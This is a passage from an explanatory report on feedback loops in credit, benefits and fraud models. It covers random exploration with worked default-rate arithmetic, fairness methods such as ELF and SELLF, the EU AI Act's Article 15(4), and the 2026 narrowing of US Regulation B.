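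A lower threshold also does harm by bringing in borrowers who will default and damage their credit records, and a more lenient fraud model leaves more customers to deal with thefts. Knowles and colleagues' argument supports counting both kinds of harm, but not preferring the lower threshold in every case.

### How much of the chain anyone has observed

None of these studies observed the whole chain from prediction to distrust to withdrawal to a worse prediction. Guyton and colleagues came closest. They studied audits that were triggered by a risk score and led people to stop claiming and filing, but they did not measure trust or follow the effect into a later model. The Dutch surveys measured trust but not what the same people did afterwards. In lending, only simulations have so far shown refusals leading to fewer applications and a worse model.

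An agency could look for the whole chain by randomly assigning many checks to some regions and few to others. It would survey claimants in both groups about their trust, count claims per 1,000 eligible adults for several years and retrain a separate model on each group's records. It would then test both models on the same random national sample of claims. Distrust would be a plausible link if, in the heavily checked regions, trust fell first, claims fell next and the model trained on those regions' records wrongly flagged more honest people. To confirm the link, the agency would have to vary how it treats people during a check while keeping the number of checks the same, because more checks also change the training data directly.

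## Breaking the loop and meeting legal duties

Random decisions can both reveal a feedback loop and break one, because they let a lender see outcomes for people its model would have turned away. The lender in the earlier example accepted 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those 600 defaulted. Of the 400 it refused, 80 would have defaulted, but the lender has no record of that.

Now the lender picks 40 of the 400 refused applicants by lottery and accepts them. This is random exploration, which means deciding a small share of cases by chance in order to observe their outcomes. On average, 8 of the 40 default. Each of the 40 had a one-in-ten chance of being picked and so represents ten refused applicants, which gives the lender an estimate of 80 defaults among the 400. Adding the 30 defaults it already knew about gives 110 in 1,000, which is the true rate of 11%.

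A single lottery will rarely produce exactly 8 defaults. With 40 loans, the 20% estimate for refused applicants has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the overall rate could be from about 6% to 16%. That range is still much narrower than the 3% to 43% the lender had before.

If a default costs the lender 5,000 and a repaid loan earns it 500, the 8 defaults cost 40,000 and the 32 repaid loans earn 16,000. The sample therefore costs 24,000, or 600 per loan. The 600 ordinary loans earn 135,000, so the sample uses up about 18% of that profit. Monedo, an online lender that approved some Spanish applications at random, bore this kind of cost because those loans went bad far more often than its ordinary ones.

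### How many loans, and to whom

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many loans.

| Random loans | Margin of error on refused applicants' default rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 points | 24,000 |
| 160 | 6 points | 96,000 |
| 640 | 3 points | 384,000 |

The lender can spread the loans over many batches of applicants, as long as the applicants and the economy stay roughly the same. How many loans it needs depends on what it wants to decide. It breaks even when 9.1% of borrowers default (500/5,500), so a 20% default rate among about 60 randomly accepted applicants would be enough to conclude that refused applicants as a whole are too risky.

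But 100 of the 400 have good credit files, and only 8% of those would default. The lender would earn an average of 60 on each loan to them and lose an average of 820 on each loan to the 300 with poor files, so the whole cost of the lottery comes from applicants with poor files. To tell a default rate of 8% from one of 9.1%, the lender would need about 2,400 loans to people with good files, but it would make money on those loans overall.

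The lender therefore has a reason to give people different chances of selection. If it accepts 20 of the 100 applicants with good files and 20 of the 300 with poor ones, the expected cost falls from 24,000 to 15,200, while the margin of error rises only from 12 to 14 points. It must then record each person's chance of selection so that it can weight the results. Each accepted applicant with a good file represents 5 applicants and each with a poor file represents 15, which gives an average estimate of 1.6 × 5 + 4.8 × 15 = 80 defaults. If the lender lost those records and treated the 40 as an even sample, it would see an average of 6.4 defaults and estimate 64 instead of 80.

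Keeping such a record takes almost no effort, and the correction to the urn model uses the same kind of weight. But a strict threshold gives some applicants no chance of approval, and no weighting of the approved applicants can make them representative of those applicants.

A lender can also combine the sample with its model's predictions using prediction-powered inference, a technique Fybish and Susnjak include in their review. The model fitted to accepted loans predicts 34 defaults among the 400. For an even sample of 40 it predicts 3.4, but 8 occur. Scaling the shortfall of 4.6 up to all 400 loans gives 46, and adding the predicted 34 again gives 80. The margin of error barely shrinks here because the model is poor at separating good risks from bad ones. With a better model, the lender would need fewer random loans.

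Exploration costs least where the model is wrongly pessimistic. The lender that refuses everyone in group B believes that 80% would repay, when the true rate is 90% and it breaks even at 85%. It would expect to lose about 880 in total on 150 loans of 100, but it actually earns about 880. About 135 of the 150 borrowers repay, a rate of 90% with a margin of error of just under 5 points. That is barely enough to show that the rate is above break-even and that the lender should have been lending to group B.

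### Who bears the risk

The 24,000 is the lender's loss. The eight borrowers who default also lose, and they would have avoided those losses if the lender had followed its model. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions about credit scores, the 40 borrowers gain 30 points on average, but that average gain does little to help the eight who default.

A lender can protect these borrowers by writing off the debt after a default. The outcome stays informative provided that borrowers don't know about the write-off in advance. The lender could also choose not to report the default to a credit bureau, where the reporting rules allow it. Offering a smaller loan would make the outcome less informative, because smaller loans are easier to repay and their default rate would not describe the ordinary loan.

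The 360 applicants not picked in the lottery are no worse off, because the lender would have refused them anyway. Refusing a qualified applicant at random is much harder to justify, and a lender rarely needs to do it, since it already sees how accepted applicants repay. The comparable step for a benefits agency is a random check, which is reasonable if the check is brief and payments continue. If the agency withholds payment until the check ends, as the IRS often does with tax-credit refunds, some honest families picked at random go without the money in the meantime.

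If a lender has solid evidence that someone cannot afford a loan, it should not leave the decision to chance or approve the loan to learn from the default. Responsible-lending rules may also forbid such a loan. Fybish and Susnjak raise a similar objection to CheckerBoard, a monitoring method that detects a model's influence on its data by deliberately misclassifying some incoming cases. They note that this may be unethical in real settings.

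If the lender excludes the riskiest 100 of the 400 from the lottery, their default rate could still be anything from 0% to 100%. That leaves the overall default rate uncertain by 10 percentage points, however many of the others the lender accepts.

### Letting flagged payments through

A card issuer can run the same kind of lottery on payments its model flags for blocking. The issuer in the earlier example blocked 120 payments, 70 of them fraudulent, and recorded all 120 as fraud. If it releases one in ten at random, 12 payments go through, on average 7 fraudulent and 5 genuine. Multiplying by ten gives the true figures of 70 and 50, so the issuer learns that its precision is 58%, not the 100% its records imply. Twelve payments are too few to rely on because the margin of error is about 28 points, but after ten such batches it falls to 9.

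The issuer should bear the fraud losses and investigate each released payment itself. If it waits for complaints, any fraud the customer overlooks will enter the sample as a genuine payment, which is the error the lottery is supposed to remove.

The issuer can limit its losses by releasing a larger share of the payments just above the threshold than of those with the highest scores, and by releasing none above a certain amount. But a very small chance of release makes the estimate less reliable. If the issuer releases one in 100 of the highest-scoring payments, each one counts 100 times in the estimate, so a single genuine payment can change it greatly.

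Fraudsters may also notice that payments the model would normally block sometimes go through. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of approval, a thief who tries a stolen card ten times can expect one payment to succeed. The issuer should therefore make the random draw once per card, so that repeated attempts get the same answer.

### What other remedies repair

Exploration supplies missing outcomes, but it doesn't correct old labels or bring back people who have stopped applying. Other remedies work on different parts of the loop.

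| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | Missing outcomes for everyone with some chance of selection | Wrong labels already in the records; people who no longer apply |
| Recorded selection probabilities | Overcounting of the kinds of cases the model picks most often | People with no chance of selection |
| Outcomes from other organisations | Missing outcomes for people who found a loan elsewhere | People who found none; defaults caused by a different price |
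| Slower retraining | Sharp swings from one version to the next | Missing outcomes and wrong labels |
| Tests before each release | Replacement of a model by a worse one | Errors that the old and new models share |
| Appeals that correct labels | Wrong labels for people who complain | Wrong labels for people who don't |
| Long-term fairness methods | The gap that the designer chose to measure | Effects that the designer did not measure or foresee |

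Appeals can even create a bias. Suppose the issuer's 50 wrongly blocked customers include 25 from each of two groups, and 20 in one group appeal successfully but only 5 in the other. After the corrections, the records contain 5 false fraud labels for the first group and 20 for the second, although the model wrongly blocked equal numbers from both. The next model will learn that difference. To prevent this, the issuer should also investigate a random sample of the blocks that nobody appealed.

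### When to retrain

Retraining more slowly makes a model's predictions swing less, but doesn't necessarily correct them. The bank that phones borrowers whose predicted risk is above 20% saw its prediction swing between 30% and 15%. If each new prediction is instead the average of the old one and the latest default rate, it soon moves only between about 20% and 25%. But it still falls just below the threshold every second round, and the bank still stops its calls. Recording who received a call would solve the problem at any retraining speed. Slower retraining has no effect for group B, because the lender has no new outcomes to learn from.

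Tests before release give more protection. The lender scores its randomly accepted applicants with both the current model and its proposed replacement, as in the frozen-copy test, and keeps the current model if the replacement wrongly refuses more people in either group. It also needs a fixed limit on wrongful refusals, because the comparison would miss the problem if both models refused everyone in group B. The lottery has to be large enough to measure these refusals reliably. Of 40 randomly accepted applicants, about 32 are good borrowers, so one changed decision among them moves the wrongful refusal rate by about 3 percentage points.

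Fybish and Susnjak rate uses of prediction by how strongly the model influences its own data and how much harm or benefit follows, and they put credit scoring in the highest class on both. For every high-impact use, they advise against "black-box" retraining and recommend redesigning the model around the result it ought to bring about, which for credit means borrowers' financial health. A lender can follow this advice and still retrain its model if people examine the new data and the effects on each group before the lender uses the new version for any decisions.

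The reviewers call their own rating of each case subjective. They rate the influence of credit scoring as strong on the grounds that the prediction directly causes the default. The Mexican card experiment casts doubt on this, since a large cut in the interest rate reduced defaults only slightly. The advice still holds, because it applies to all high-impact uses, whether the model's influence is strong or weak.

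Fraud teams can't spend months examining every update while a new attack is under way. They can change narrow blocking rules weekly after an automatic check, as in the Coinbase test, and change the main model only after a full review.

### Methods that aim at long-term fairness

The tests described so far compare errors at the time of a decision. A lender may also want to predict whether a new model will leave a group better or worse off two years later. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) shows how to estimate this from old decisions if the lender recorded the probability of each one.

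Suppose the current policy approves borderline applicants with a probability of 20%, and a proposed one would approve 60%. Two years after the decision, the credit scores of those who got a loan have risen by 30 points on average, and the scores of those who didn't have fallen by 10. The average change under the current policy is 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = −2 points. To estimate the effect of the new policy without trying it on anyone, the lender gives each approved person a weight of 3 (0.6/0.2) and each refused person a weight of 0.5 (0.4/0.8). The estimated average change is then 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 10 = +14 points.

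Weber and colleagues' algorithm, ELF, divides the records into two parts. It uses one to choose an accurate model that also looks good for each group, and the other to cautiously estimate that model's long-term effect. ELF returns no model unless the estimate shows that every group would do at least as well as under the current one. Weber and colleagues proved that the chance of ELF returning a harmful model stays below a limit the user sets.

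They tested ELF on records of young people in American foster care, with a model that predicted who would have a full-time job. They altered the job labels and made up the formula for the long-term effects, so the results are not evidence about foster care itself. With a limit of 10%, ELF never returned a model that failed the condition, while standard fairness methods always failed it for Black youths. Because ELF is cautious, its models were 83% accurate with 1,000 records, against more than 90% for the other methods, and it returned no model with fewer records.

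The guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since the lender collected the data. This assumption is demanding because a two-year effect takes at least two years to observe. A lender that used ELF in 2026 would be relying on how loans made in 2024 or earlier affected people.

ELF also needs labels for its accuracy measure, and lenders lack them for refused applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a fairness check can fail badly when it uses only accepted applicants. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay, and the lender approves 90 of them in one group and 60 in the other. The approval rates differ by 30 points. A check that uses only accepted applicants would always find a gap of zero, because everyone in its data was approved.

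Filling in the missing labels with predictions doesn't fully solve this. For the difference between two groups' repayment rates, Valdrighi and colleagues proved that

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and ε is the average error in the repayment predicted for those it refuses. If both groups repay equally often, but the lender refuses 20% of one group and underestimates their repayment by 5 points, and refuses 60% of the other and underestimates theirs by 15, the measured gap is −1 + 9 = 8 points. The lender sees a difference in creditworthiness that its own refusals have produced.

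SELLF predicts the missing labels and learns a lending policy at the same time. It penalises a policy if the measured gap is too large. It also penalises a policy whose refused applicants differ too much from the people it has accepted before, because the predictions are then unreliable. This second penalty pushes the policy to explore.

They tested it in a simulation that starts from real American credit scores, grouped into ten levels. A borrower moves up one level after repaying and down one after defaulting, while an applicant who is refused stays at the same level. The lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. The table shows averages over ten runs. Its profit figures are the paper's reward figures minus the 1,000 units each lender starts with.

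| Lending policy | Gap in approval rates among people who would repay | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 38 points | 625 |
| Three fairness methods that saw accepted applicants' labels only | 30 to 41 points | 627 to 630 |
| Fairness method that saw everyone's true label | 5 points | 157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 246 |
| SELLF, with no chance for the weakest applicants | 5 points | 326 |

(The paper's text gives SELLF's gap as 5 points.) The three fairness methods achieved almost nothing, because the gap they tried to close always looked like zero. SELLF nearly closed the real gap but lost about 60% of the profit. The last row shows a version in which the lender refused anyone whose chance of approval would have been below 25%, and it kept about half the profit. That is encouraging for a lender unwilling to lend by chance to people who are very likely to default.

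SELLF is not ready for use in a bank. It learned from 500,000 simulated decisions, and Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that learning by trying out policies on real people may not be feasible. The method can also use group membership in its decisions, which the law may forbid. It worked less well in a simulation of admissions to a Brazilian exam-preparation course. The aim was to bring the groups' pass rates within 5 points of each other, but neither SELLF nor any other method got the gap below 12.

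### The European Union's clause on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. This rule comes from the European Commission's *Article 15* as it stood before the July 2026 amendments to the Act, so a lender should check the current consolidated text before relying on it.

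A credit model that refits itself every night on the latest repayments clearly continues to learn. A lender whose analysts refit a scorecard once a year and release it as a new version could argue that its system does not, although the same loop runs through its training data, only more slowly. The clause does not settle whether such a system continues to learn, and it sets no test for how much reduction is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15's robustness provisions more generally.

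The clause did not yet bind lenders in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Credit assessment is one of those uses, according to the National Law Review. The same duties may not apply to a firm whose model only detects fraud, which the firm can check in the annex.

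The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. A developer that follows an official standard is presumed to have complied with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Lenders with older models may be exempt from the clause for much longer. If a system is in use before the start date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts, because it alters the model's weights but perhaps not its design. A lender could therefore keep a 2026 model in a feedback loop for years and claim that its design had not changed significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even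 if their design stays the same.

European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, which makes it hard to compare errors between groups. The new Article 4a of the amended Act already helps assessors by letting developers of high-risk systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The permission also covers other AI systems and organisations that use high-risk ones, and the article specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The organisation must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share them with anyone, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The article does not require this work for other AI systems or from organisations that only use a high-risk one.

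### The narrowing of American fair-lending rules

American law has approached the problem through its effects on borrowers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, applies it through Regulation B. In 2026 the Bureau narrowed that regulation in three ways that matter for feedback loops.

*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the changes. It is a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents organisations suing the Bureau, and it gives their case but not the Bureau's reasons. A lender should therefore read the rule itself before changing its practice.

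The largest change concerns disparate impact, which is discrimination through a policy's effects, whether or not anyone intended it. Regulation B used to forbid lending policies that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, but Rouzer reports that the Bureau has reversed this ban. A loop can harm a group in this way. The lender that refuses group B may not have intended to discriminate, and its model may not include group membership. Under the old rule, applicants from a protected group could have challenged the effect, and an estimate that was wrong only because the lender had never tested it would have been a weak justification. Deliberate discrimination is still illegal under the Act, and other federal or state laws may still cover unintended effects.

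The Bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. According to the press release, that ban had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they placed branches or advertised. The change is relevant to the loop in which refusals and neglect shrink the pool of applicants. An audit of approval rates cannot detect that loop.

On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts to stop the changes. This appears to be the suit covered in Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

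The remaining change affects how a lender may design its lottery. Regulation B had allowed special purpose credit programmes, which extended credit to groups that had been shut out, but the new rule prohibits some of these programmes. A lottery that gives every refused applicant with the same credit file the same chance does not need such a programme. A lender would now take a serious legal risk if it gave better odds to members of a racial group because it had refused nearly all of them and so knew least about them. It can instead raise the odds for everyone with a thin credit file, or run the lottery for longer, until enough members of the group have received loans.
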